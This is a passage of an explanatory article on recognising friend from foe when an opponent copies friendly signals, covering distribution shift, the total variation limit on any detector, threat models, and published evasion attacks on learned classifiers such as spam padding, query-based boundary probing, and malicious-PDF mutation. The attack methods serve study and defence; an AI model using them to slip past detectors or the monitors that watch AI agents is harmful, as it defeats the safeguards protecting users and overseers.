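# Friend-or-foe recognition when the opponent copies the friendly signals

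## What friend-or-foe recognition is and why a good mimic passes

Friend-or-foe recognition is the task of deciding whether a newcomer belongs to one's own side, using only what one can measure about it. The phrase comes from air defence, where an operator has to decide whether an aircraft on a radar screen is friendly. Antivirus software does the same when it sorts harmless programs from malicious ones, as does a network monitor when it looks for intrusions in ordinary traffic. Many of these systems now learn the deciding rule from examples instead of relying on a person to write it. A recogniser is a learned system of this kind, which sorts what it meets into friend and foe, or into trusted and untrusted.

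A recogniser infers the allegiance of an aircraft or the purpose of a program from signals, because no instrument measures either directly. Signals are measurable properties such as a radar return, the frequency of each byte value in a file, or a style of writing. This works well enough while friends and foes differ in those properties for reasons that nobody manipulates. It works less well when an opponent learns which signals count as friendly and is able to copy them. A foe that has changed its signals to match those of friends is called a mimic, and the closeness of its copy limits how well any recogniser, however sophisticated, can tell it from a friend.

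### From labelled examples to a decision

Training starts from labelled examples, which are recorded signals paired with the correct answers. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, a project report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) generated 715 three-dimensional objects in four shapes (cylinder, cone, domed cylinder and hourglass). They simulated 1,000 radar images of each object, varying the viewing position and background noise, and trained a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, to name the shape in an image.

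For each training image, the network computes a probability for every shape. A formula called the loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct label, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats this over a very large number of images. Nobody describes a cone to the network. The weights come to reflect whatever regularities in the images reduced the loss, including ones an engineer would never have picked.

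A friend-or-foe recogniser has two labels instead of four shapes. It gives each newcomer a score, which is higher the more the newcomer looks like the friends in the training data, and accepts the newcomer as a friend if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. It can wrongly accept a foe, which is a false acceptance, or wrongly reject a friend, which is a false rejection. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite. Radar engineers face the same trade-off. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC*, a teaching page on detection theory, describes receivers that keep adjusting their threshold to hold the false alarm rate constant, so the detection rate depends on how far the target stands out from the noise.

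Developers test a recogniser by keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting its errors on them. This catches a system that has merely memorised its training examples. Goodwin and colleagues use the standard term, generalisation, for good performance on unseen data. But the held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, with the same sensors, months and foes, so a good score on them supports predictions about more data of that kind and very little else.

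Training a recognition rule assumes that the training data and the data in use follow the same probability distribution, so that each combination of signals appears about as often in both. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) treats this as the basic principle of machine learning and notes that changes in malicious software undermine it. An opponent has every reason to break the assumption and may be able to do so before the rule is deployed. Goodwin and colleagues note that in ballistic missile defence, the adversary controls what the defence observes during the adversary's own capability tests. The adversary may therefore have planted some of the examples used to train the rule, which is called poisoning.

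### How data in use come to differ from training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used half a dozen names for the same thing, and sometimes one name for different things, and proposed a set of definitions. The main kinds apply to friend-or-foe recognition as follows.

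| What shifts | Usual name | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of signals that turn up | Covariate shift | What each signal says about friend or foe | More aircraft fly low in winter, and a low flyer is as likely to be friendly as before |
| The share of foes | Prior probability shift | How friends look and how foes look | Twice as many foes arrive, with the same appearance as before |
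| What a signal means | Concept shift | The share of foes | Hostile pilots begin to use a corridor that only friendly pilots used |

In symbols, write x for the signals and y for the label. Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of the signals, and leaves P(y|x), the probability of each label given the signals, as it was. Prior probability shift changes P(y) and leaves P(x|y). For concept shift Moreno-Torres and colleagues give two versions, depending on what causes what. Where the signals determine the label, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays fixed. Where the label produces the signals, as a disease produces symptoms, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed. Friend-or-foe recognition mostly resembles the disease case, since being a bomber is what gives a bomber its radar return. (Strictly, their definition confines covariate shift to problems in which the signals determine the label.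 Writers on security tend to apply the term more loosely.)

These shifts harm the recogniser in different ways. Under covariate shift, it meets more inputs from regions where it had few training examples and where its learned boundary may be badly placed. If only the share of foes changes, both error rates stay the same. The recogniser still accepts the same percentage of foes, so twice as many foes lead to twice as many false acceptances. Concept shift is the worst of the three, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it the hardest that researchers had tackled. It can also be very hard to detect. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a work on detecting cyberattacks, notes that such a change can invalidate the decision boundary even when the distribution of the observed data has not changed.

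Real data usually shift in several ways at once. In *ADAPT*, a study of malware detection, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) observe that the kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in a finite sample, which is why security researchers tend to call all of them "concept drift". They estimated covariate shift and concept shift in two collections of Android programs and found that both grew over the first year of testing.

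For a defender, the cause of a shift often matters more than its statistical type. Natural drift is distribution shift that nobody causes to deceive the recogniser. It often arises, as Alam and colleagues describe, when honest developers add functions to their programs or an operating system changes the interfaces that programs call. Adversarial adaptation is distribution shift that an opponent causes in response to the recogniser. For example, according to earlier research that *Trident* (2026) summarises, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results, and rewrite the code until no scanner reports it.

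Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift in three ways. Adversarial drift changes only the foes' data. It depends on which recogniser the defender has deployed, because the opponent probes that recogniser first. It also aims to make that recogniser fail, so a change in the foes' behaviour that does the defender no harm does not count. Because the opponent adapts to the deployed recogniser, the defender's choice of rule partly determines what future foes will look like, whereas it does not affect drift caused by weather or software updates.

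The marks of friend and foe are less clear in data than in theory. The one about foes has some support. Alam and colleagues found that their models assigned consistently lower confidence to malicious programs than to harmless ones, which they interpret as a sign that drift mainly affects the malicious class. But friends drift too, and an opponent can exploit that. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a work on network intrusion, includes in its threat model an adversary who shapes hostile traffic to resemble an ordinary change in legitimate traffic. A defender who attributes such a change to natural drift would be making a reasonable mistake.

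### Mimics, concealment and decoys

Besides mimicking a friend, an opponent can conceal itself or use decoys. A mimic copies a friend's signals, as when a malware author pads a program with code from a popular application until its byte frequencies match those of legitimate software. Concealment means changing signals so as not to look like a known foe, without looking like a friend. For example, the zebra stripes on the Russian trucks that RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* described in June 2026 make them unlike the trucks in a drone's training images but no more like civilian lorries. A decoy is a harmless object built to look like a foe so that the defender wastes effort on it, such as a cheap unarmed drone that draws an expensive missile.

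The distinction between concealment, mimicry and decoys matters because the same recogniser can be strong against one and helpless against another. With cameras that compare faces, someone on a wanted list succeeds by matching nobody on the list, for which a hood or a heavy beard may be enough, while someone travelling on a stolen passport has to match one particular face. A recogniser that accepts only newcomers with a high friendly score will usually turn away a concealed foe, because looking unfamiliar doesn't raise the score. It won't turn away a mimic, whose friendly score is high. A decoy doesn't need to be accepted, because its purpose is to be rejected and make the defender spend resources on a response.

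### Ten thousand arrivals

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage mimics can do before the usual measure of performance changes. Suppose 10,000 newcomers arrive, of whom 9,800 are friends and 200 are foes. The recogniser accepts 99% of friends and 3% of foes, so it accepts 9,702 friends and refuses 98, and it accepts 6 foes and refuses 194. Now suppose that 100 of the foes become mimics, and that the recogniser accepts 90% of mimics. The friends and the other 100 foes stay the same.

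| Invented example | No mimics | 100 of the 200 foes are mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Friends refused | 98 | 98 |
| Foes accepted | 6 | 93 |
| Foes stopped | 97% | 53.5% |
| Correct decisions, all arrivals | 98.96% | 98.09% |
| Foes among those accepted | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 105 |

Ninety of the mimics enter, together with 3 of the unchanged foes. The number of foes inside has risen more than fifteenfold, but overall accuracy has dropped by less than one percentage point because foes make up only 2% of arrivals. A recogniser that accepted everybody would be right 98% of the time. The original recogniser was 0.96 percentage points more accurate than that, and after the mimics arrive it is 0.09 points more accurate. Anyone judging such a system should ask for the two error rates separately, and ask which foes the testers used.

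The example is also a pure case of concept shift. The share of foes is still 2% and friends look the same, but the foes' signals have changed, so a friendly appearance is now weaker evidence that a newcomer is a friend. A newcomer whom the recogniser accepts is about fifteen times as likely to be a foe as before.

### The limit on every rule

The defender could try to build a better recogniser, one that accepts fewer than 90% of the mimics. Whether one can exist is determined by a statistical measure of how much the mimics' signals differ from the friends' signals.

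Take any set A of possible signal readings. Write F(A) for the share of friends whose readings fall in A, and M(A) for the share of mimics whose readings do. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

TV(F, M) = largest value of |F(A) − M(A)| over all sets A = ½ Σ |f(x) − m(x)|

In the second form, f(x) and m(x) are the probabilities of a single reading x among friends and among mimics. The sum is over all readings and becomes an integral for continuous signals. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

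The limit follows in one step. A recogniser accepts some readings and refuses the rest. Call the accepted set A. The share of friends accepted is then F(A), the share of mimics accepted is M(A), and the gap between them cannot be larger than the largest gap there is:

share of friends accepted − share of mimics accepted ≤ TV(F, M)

Deciding doubtful cases at random does not get around this limit, because a randomised rule only averages over fixed ones. The inequality is textbook material and holds for both hand-written rules and the largest neural networks. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses it to bound how well software can tell students' essays from machine-written ones, and does not claim it as new.

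At a distance of 0.1, a recogniser that accepts 99% of friends must accept at least 89% of mimics. To accept only 10% of mimics, it must reject at least 80% of friends.

The 89% is a minimum, and the true figure can be higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the recogniser measures one signal with three possible readings. Friends give low, medium and high readings 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and mimics give them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The distance is half the sum of the differences, (10 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 10 points, or 0.1. Accepting only low readings achieves the full 10-point gap, with 70% of friends and 60% of mimics accepted, but an airport could not operate if it refused three friends in ten. To accept 99% of friends and as few mimics as possible, the rule has to accept every low and medium reading and four-fifths of the high ones, which lets in 98% of mimics. A rule can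 get close to the minimum only when the flaw in the copies appears in readings that friends rarely give. If nine mimics in ten were perfect and the tenth gave a reading that no friend ever gives, the distance would again be 0.1, but a rule could accept all friends and stop that tenth mimic every time.

This bound can't be improved in general, because the best possible test achieves it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test between two known distributions, the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is exactly 1 minus the total variation distance, as *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) sets out. At a distance of 0.1, the errors add up to at least 0.9. In Garland's equivalent statement, the best possible rule is right ½(1 + TV) of the time on an even mixture of the two groups. Here that means 55%, compared with 50% for a coin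 flip.

The distance in the formula is between measurements. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which applies the bound to monitors that watch software agents for failures, stresses that this distance covers everything the monitor receives and nothing else. A recogniser that measures only speed and altitude cannot distinguish two aircraft flying at the same speed and altitude, even if their engines and crews differ. Measuring another property can increase the distance and can never reduce it, but using a cleverer model on the same measurements does not change it.

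Friends also differ among themselves, which helps the mimic because it can choose which friend to copy. Garland works this out for a university, where each student has their own style and the assessor usually does not know it. The students are the friends and the machine-written text is the foe. If the text lies at a distance of 0.05 from the most similar student, and the university allows no student more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, then a detector that sees one essay can catch at most 6% of machine-written work. Garland's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these distances for individual students. But the reasoning applies to any defender who promises to treat every kind of friend fairly, including the unusual ones.

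A defender with samples of both groups can estimate a lower bound on the distance by training a classifier to separate friends from mimics and testing it on equal numbers of fresh examples from each group. If the classifier is right a fraction a of the time, the distance is at least 2a − 1, give or take sampling error. An accuracy of 80% puts the distance at 0.6 or more. An accuracy of 52% proves almost nothing, since the mimics may be excellent or the classifier may be poor, and Garland warns against treating such a result as proof that the groups overlap. That conclusion always requires an argument that the classifier was close to the best possible.

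The figures above apply to a single observation, and a mimic is easier to detect over several independent ones. Garland cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection at distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about a hundred at a distance of 0.1. A correspondent who writes every day may eventually supply that many, but an aircraft that crosses a border once does not, even if radar takes a hundred successive readings of it, because those readings are far from independent.

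### Retraining against a perfect copy

When mimics begin to get through, the obvious response is to collect some, label them as foes and retrain the recognition rule. The result is an updated rule, meaning one retrained on data gathered after deployment, whereas a frozen rule stays unchanged. Retraining helps only if the mimics failed to copy some part of the friendly signals.

A toy example from Sethi and Kantardzic has two signals, each either 0 or 1. Friends show (1, 1) and foes show (0, 0). Suppose the recogniser checks only the first signal. Attackers who probe it learn that the first signal has to be 1 but cannot learn whether the second matters, so some of them will send (1, 0). Once the defender has labelled a few of these attacks, retraining works because the second signal separates them from friends.

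Now suppose the attackers copy both signals and send (1, 1). The new training data contain identical entries with opposite labels. A rule that uses only these two signals must treat the mimics and the friends who send (1, 1) alike. More examples only give a more precise estimate of the share of (1, 1) entries that are foes. With 9,800 friends and 100 perfect mimics (again, invented numbers), that share is about 1%, and a training program that minimises errors will still accept every (1, 1) entry. The limit leads to the same conclusion. The distance is 0, so the two acceptance rates are equal at every threshold, however many times the same signals are checked.

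Sethi and Kantardzic call this outcome data nullification, a term from earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues. Once it has happened, they write, the defender cannot retrain on the existing signals and has to redesign the system, which means laboriously examining individual cases to work out which were attacks and what else could be measured. A perfect copy is an extreme case, and an opponent may find some signals easy to imitate and others close to impossible. But the defender's ability to recognise mimics declines gradually as the copy improves. At a distance of 0.02, a retrained rule that still accepts 99% of friends can stop at most 3% of the mimics, however many examples the defender has collected.

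## Describing the opponent and setting the threshold

How closely a foe copies a friend's signals depends on what the foe knows, what it can change and what resources it is willing to use. A designer who writes these down before building anything can estimate which foes would bother to mimic, and whether a stricter threshold would deter them.

### Six entries in a threat description

Security engineers call such a description a threat model. For a friend-or-foe recogniser it needs six entries: the foe's goal, its knowledge of the rule and of friendly signals, the signals it can change, the number of tries it gets, the feedback from each try, and the cost. Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle Features of Device Authentication*, supply nearly all of these for attacks on three systems that recognise a device on a network by quirks such as the timing of its data packets. (Engineers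 call this device authentication, but the systems judge by appearance, and no device has to prove that it holds a secret.)

| Entry | The impostor that Garcia and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Goal | Acceptance under the name of any other registered device |
| Knowledge | How the server turns traffic into a signature, but neither the trained rule nor any other device's signature |
| What it can change | The signature of the one registered device it owns |
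| Number of tries | Limited, with a cap that the researchers varied |
| Feedback | Yes or no |
| Cost | Counted only in failed attempts |

The impostor starts by submitting its own signature under its own name and distorts it until the server rejects it. The distorted signature has then left the impostor's own region and may have entered another device's, so the impostor tries it under other names until the server accepts it. This fooled the systems reliably after 30 to 80 failed attempts and raised the false acceptance rate to between 24% and 67%, depending on the system and the number of tries. The impostor didn't need to have seen a friend's signals, because it could learn enough from the server's yes-or-no answers. Garcia and colleagues later reduced the rate to 1% for one system by changing how it was trained and how it made decisions.

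The number of tries matters even if the foe learns nothing from them. For example, if a foe has a 3% chance of being accepted on each try, it has about a 60% chance of being accepted at least once in 30 independent tries.

### Where mimicry sits in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on learned systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Only a few of its entries apply to mimicry. In this vocabulary, a mimic's goal is an integrity violation, which means making the system produce the answer the attacker wants. Of the six capabilities listed, a mimic always needs control of test data, which here means control of its own signals, and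 often needs query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results.

| NIST entry | Code | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | A foe changes its own signals so that a deployed recogniser misjudges it, by mimicry or by concealment |
| Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 | The same, by a foe that knows nothing of the rule except its answers to queries |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | A foe learns about the rule itself, for instance to rehearse against a copy |
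| Targeted and backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.024 and .023 | A foe plants training examples so that the rule later accepts particular foes, or any foe that shows a chosen pattern |

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Some grey-box attackers have data similar to the training data. This case matters for mimicry because an opponent who cannot see the recognition rule may still be able to observe friends. Anyone can record airliners or download popular programs, for example. A threat description should therefore state separately what the opponent knows about the rule and what they know about friends.

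Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. A recogniser that returns its score shows the attacker whether each change helped, while one that returns only a verdict forces the attacker to search for the boundary. Withholding the score is sensible but adds little protection, because attacks exist for both cases and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker may not need to query the target at all. It can train a substitute recogniser and refine the disguise on that, and the result often works on the real one. Researchers used a substitute model to get past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint.

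Most research on evasion studies changes too small for a person to notice. A mimic can change anything, as long as it can still do its job. Real attackers also tend to be cruder than those in the literature, so a description of the opponent that lists only sophisticated attackers would miss most of them. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake login pages) had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. ID.me, a company that checks faces for US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

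NIST does not classify attacks by cost, so the designer has to add that property. Three models from computer science show how to use it.

### When each side knows the other's costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat recognition as a game between a classifier and an adversary who each try to maximise their own utility. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and it may also pay to measure a signal. The adversary gains when the classifier accepts a foe, and pays for every signal it alters. It therefore looks for the cheapest change that would get the foe accepted, and makes that change only if

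cost of the cheapest sufficient change < value of acceptance − value of refusal

They worked this out for naive Bayes, then the usual kind of spam filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ordinary mail, and blocks a message if the weights total more than a limit. A spammer who knows the weights can calculate how far a message exceeds the limit and add the words with the most negative weights until it no longer does. In the experiments, a spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each added word, so adding more than 20 words would have left the spammer worse off.

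The filter can anticipate this. For each incoming message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

It then compares this with the probability that an honest sender wrote x′. Dalvi and colleagues tried both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

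| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, at a fixed price per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, at a price per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter, but a filter designed to anticipate this caught nearly all of them without blocking any legitimate mail. This is consistent with the limit set by total variation distance, because the spammers changed their messages only as much as they needed to cross the old boundary, and the padded messages are presumably still quite unlike legitimate mail.

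The model's weak point is how much each side must know. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter's weights but does not expect the filter to adapt, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. When they ran the game for more rounds, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers dropped the words they had added once those words came to look suspicious, then used them again once they looked innocent. The part of the model that covers the cost of measuring signals also remains untested, because reading the words of an email takes almost no effort.

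### Learning the rule by querying it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and instead let it learn by experiment. Their attacker knows which signals the recogniser uses and how much each change would disadvantage it. It starts with one example that the rule accepts and one that the rule refuses. It can submit anything it likes, but learns only whether the rule accepts each submission. It tries to find a disguise that passes with little disadvantage to itself, which may take far less knowledge than reconstructing the whole rule.

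The attack works on linear rules, which multiply each signal by a weight and compare the total with a threshold. The description below is for continuous signals, such as speed or packet timing.

1. Start from the refused example and change its signals one at a time to match the accepted example. At some point the verdict flips, and the signal changed last must carry weight.
2. Adjust that signal by repeated halving until the example sits almost exactly on the boundary.
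3. From there, move each other signal on its own until the verdict flips. The distance it had to move reveals its weight.
4. Disguise the foe by changing the one signal with the most weight per unit of cost.

Lowd and Meek prove that this comes as close as the attacker likes to the disguise that requires the least change, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Signals that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder to handle, because even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable. The attacker can manage without knowing this. It starts with the accepted message, undoes differences from the spam it wants to send or swaps two differences for one, and keeps each step that the filter still accepts. If every change counts equally, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number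 of changes.

They tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set to block 10% of legitimate mail, a very strict setting. The typical disguise changed 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. More than half the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the filter's decision.

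An attack that needs 9,000 tries is practical for a spammer with a test account but not for a pilot approaching a border, so the number of tries needed does protect some recognisers. However, Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say that an attacker with domain knowledge could manage with far fewer. Their proofs do not cover non-linear rules, verdicts with random errors, or a filter that changes while the attacker is probing it.

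If the opponent can easily probe the system, the safest entry under "knowledge" is that the opponent knows the rule. Cryptographers have long made this assumption. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) cites it as Kerckhoffs's principle, under which designers rely little on secrecy and assume that the adversary knows the system.

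### When friends also pay to cross

Only foes change their signals in Dalvi's game, but friends may have reason to do so as well. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which both can. The paper is concerned more with school admissions and credit scoring than with malware. In its example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school until parents, learning that admissions officers count books, buy large numbers of them.

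A player called the Jury publishes a rule for accepting or refusing a second player, the Contestant. The Contestant sees the rule and may change its signals at a known cost before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant by what it was before the change, so it picks the rule that will be most accurate after the Contestant has responded. Hardt and colleagues score refusal as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a Contestant that would be refused gains 2 by getting accepted. It changes its signals if and only if the lowest cost of getting accepted is less than 2.

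How hard that is depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call costs separable when the cost of a move is the price of the new position minus the price of the current one, and never below zero. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of 50 books. An applicant who needs to cross will choose the cheapest position that the rule accepts, so the Jury has to decide how expensive that position should be. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. On spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, it did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was wrong.

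With arbitrary costs, even finding an approximately optimal rule is intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, is also hard in the worst case.

The model also reveals a burden on friends that error rates don't measure. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people who score 50 or more are qualified, and others can pay to raise their scores. Moving the pass mark to 52 restores perfect accuracy, because no unqualified person finds it worth paying to reach it. But qualified people who score 50 or 51 now have to pay as well. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter boundaries of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. An honest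 software company bears the same kind of burden when it rewrites a program because a virus scanner keeps blocking it.

This model also assumes that both sides know a lot. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the literature assumes applicants know the rule exactly, and studies what happens when they have to estimate it from samples. According to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), most work in the field also assumes that the designer knows precisely how people would respond to any rule. That assumption is optimistic for an admissions office, and more so for an air force facing an enemy that hides its budget.

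### How common and how costly foes are

Biologists have also studied how to choose the threshold. An odd egg in a bird's nest may be a cuckoo's or the bird's own, and the bird can lose a brood by mistaking either for the other. In 1989 the biologist Reeve proposed a model of this choice. As Suarez et al. (2020) describe it, an animal compares what it meets with an internal template and accepts anything whose dissimilarity is below a threshold. (A recogniser's score measures likeness, so it accepts above the threshold instead.) Scharf et al. (2020) explain that the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable individuals and on how much each kind of error harms it. Reeve wrote about members of the same species. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) extended the framework to recognition between species and even between living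 and non-living things.

The same reasoning gives a recogniser its threshold. Let π be the share of foes among arrivals, and let C be the cost of admitting one foe, measured in rejected friends. For a signal reading x, write f(x) for its probability among friends and g(x) for its probability among foes. Accepting everyone who gives that reading has an expected cost of π × C × g(x) per arrival, and refusing them all costs (1 − π) × f(x). So the recogniser should accept when

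f(x) / g(x) > π × C / (1 − π)

Suppose, as an invented example, that admitting one foe does as much harm as rejecting 10 friends. If 2% of arrivals are foes, the right-hand side is about 0.2, and the recogniser should accept even a reading that foes produce four times as often as friends. If 20% are foes, the right-hand side is 2.5, and the recogniser should accept only readings that friends produce at least 2.5 times as often as foes. A threshold set for a quiet airport would therefore be badly wrong at a contested border, even with the same aircraft and radar.

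This calculation treats g, the foes' signals, as fixed while the threshold moves. That is reasonable for a single bird, since its strictness won't change the cuckoo's egg already in its nest. It is less reasonable when opponents study the recogniser, because a stricter threshold also changes how many of them find mimicry worthwhile.

### Pricing out a mimic

The two ideas can be combined in one example, again with invented numbers. It uses the same 9,800 friends, 200 foes and acceptance rates as before, with 100 of the foes able to mimic. If acceptance is worth 1,000 to a foe, a disguise that raises its chance from 3% to 90% is worth

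1,000 × (0.90 − 0.03) = 870

A foe will pay up to 870 for a disguise. At the current threshold, a good enough copy of the friendly signals costs 600, so all 100 would-be mimics buy one. A stricter threshold requires a closer copy, which costs 1,200, so none of them buys it. The stricter threshold also rejects 5% of friends instead of 1%.

| Invented example | Present threshold | Stricter threshold |
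|---|---|---|
| Cost of a good enough copy | 600 | 1,200 |
| Foe's profit from mimicry | 270 | −330 |
| Would-be mimics accepted, of 100 | 90 | 3 |
| Friends refused, of 9,800 | 98 | 490 |

The change keeps out 87 foes and turns away 392 more friends, or about 4.5 friends per foe. It is worth making if one admitted foe costs more than about 4.5 rejected friends. For a bomber it obviously does, and for a spam message it obviously doesn't. (The table leaves the undisguised foe's chance at 3%. A stricter threshold would probably lower it a little, which would slightly favour the change.)

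The answer depends on how many foes would consider mimicking and how much they value entry, and the defender can only guess at both. With 10 would-be mimics instead of 100, the same change turns away 45 friends for each foe it keeps out. Foes who value entry at less than about 690 don't mimic under either threshold, and those who value it at more than about 1,380 mimic under both, so the stricter threshold deters only the foes in between. If half of the 100 would-be mimics valued entry at 2,000, they would pay the 1,200 and most would get in, and the number of friends turned away per foe kept out would double to about 9.

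The example also assumes that every foe pays for its own disguise. A malware author who spends 1,200 once and sends out 100 copies of the disguised program pays 12 per copy, and no plausible threshold would deter them. A threat description should therefore list the cost per successful entry, including the cost of learning the rule.

Foes who keep mimicking friends after the threshold rises, and still get past it, are likely to be the ones that retraining cannot remove. Sethi and colleagues compare a rule that accepts only a narrow range of readings around known friends with a looser one. The narrow rule is harder to get past, but any attack that succeeds must fall among the friends' own readings. The looser rule lets in more attacks, but many of them still differ visibly from friends, so the defender can spot them later and retrain.

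## Choosing signals that are hard to copy

A stricter threshold deters mimics only if a closer copy is harder to make, and that depends on which signals the score uses. A foe may need a new engine to change one signal but only a tin of paint to change another. Training does not account for this difference because the loss function has no term for how hard a signal is to change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that colour alone sorts 98% of the aircraft in a training collection correctly, and that the radar echo of the engine's turning blades sorts 90%. A program trained to minimise errors will rely mostly on colour. Once the foes repaint their aircraft in friendly colours, the engine echo is as informative as before, but the program gives it too little weight to override colour.

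Tong, Li and colleagues point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) that many of the signals most strongly associated with malicious PDF files reflect only the attackers' laziness. One is whether the file names an author, and an attacker can add a name with a few keystrokes.

### From a list of signals to a new rule

A designer can correct for this in five steps.

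1. List the signals. If a neural network works out its own, list the measurements it receives.
2. Estimate what it would cost a foe to copy each one, including equipment and the effort of finding out what friends look like.
3. Ask which signals a foe cannot change without losing the ability to do what it came for.
4. Retrain the rule so that it depends on the expensive signals.
5. Measure both error rates again on friends and on undisguised foes, to see how much accuracy the change has cost.

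| Invented example | Aircraft sorted correctly | Cost of copying | What the foe loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98% | A day's painting | Nothing |
| Use of a friendly air corridor | 94% | Extra fuel | A direct route |
| Radar echo of the engine | 90% | A different engine | Perhaps speed or range |
| Room for a bomb load | 80% | A different aircraft | Its purpose |

If all four signals together sort 99% of undisguised aircraft correctly and the bottom two sort 93%, using only the bottom two lowers accuracy on those aircraft by six percentage points but gives the designer a rule that repainting can't defeat. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many foes would have repainted.

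A signal that a foe cannot get rid of, like the one in the last row, is useful only to the extent that friends lack it. A bomber needs room for bombs, but friendly transport aircraft have plenty of room too.

### Signals that a malicious PDF cannot lose

A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and sometimes scripts. Attackers typically hide harmful code in a script that runs when somebody opens the file. Tong and colleagues studied four detectors of these malicious files. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree a file contains, and its successor, Hidost, merges similar paths to leave 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 properties of the content, such as file size and keyword counts. One version uses the values themselves, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

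The researchers looked for what they call conserved features, meaning signals that an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They found them by experiment:

1. Delete one object from a malicious file and open the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does. If the malicious behaviour still appears, the object's path is not conserved.
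2. For each remaining path, swap in an object from a harmless file and run the file again. If the behaviour survives the swap, the path is not conserved either.
3. Pool the results from many files. Discard a path, and any path that depends on it, if it proved dispensable in at least three times as many files as it proved essential.

The comparison left eight paths for SL2013 and seven for Hidost, and a similar one left four signals for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Four of SL2013's eight paths involve JavaScript, and one is the list of pages, which harmless files also have. A standard statistical method for discarding weak signals, set to keep eight, kept only three of the conserved paths. It had to keep 510 signals to include all eight.

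Tong and colleagues attacked the recognisers mainly with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. It keeps the variants that the recogniser scores as less malicious and checks in the sandbox that they still do damage. They ran it on 100 malicious files held out from training.

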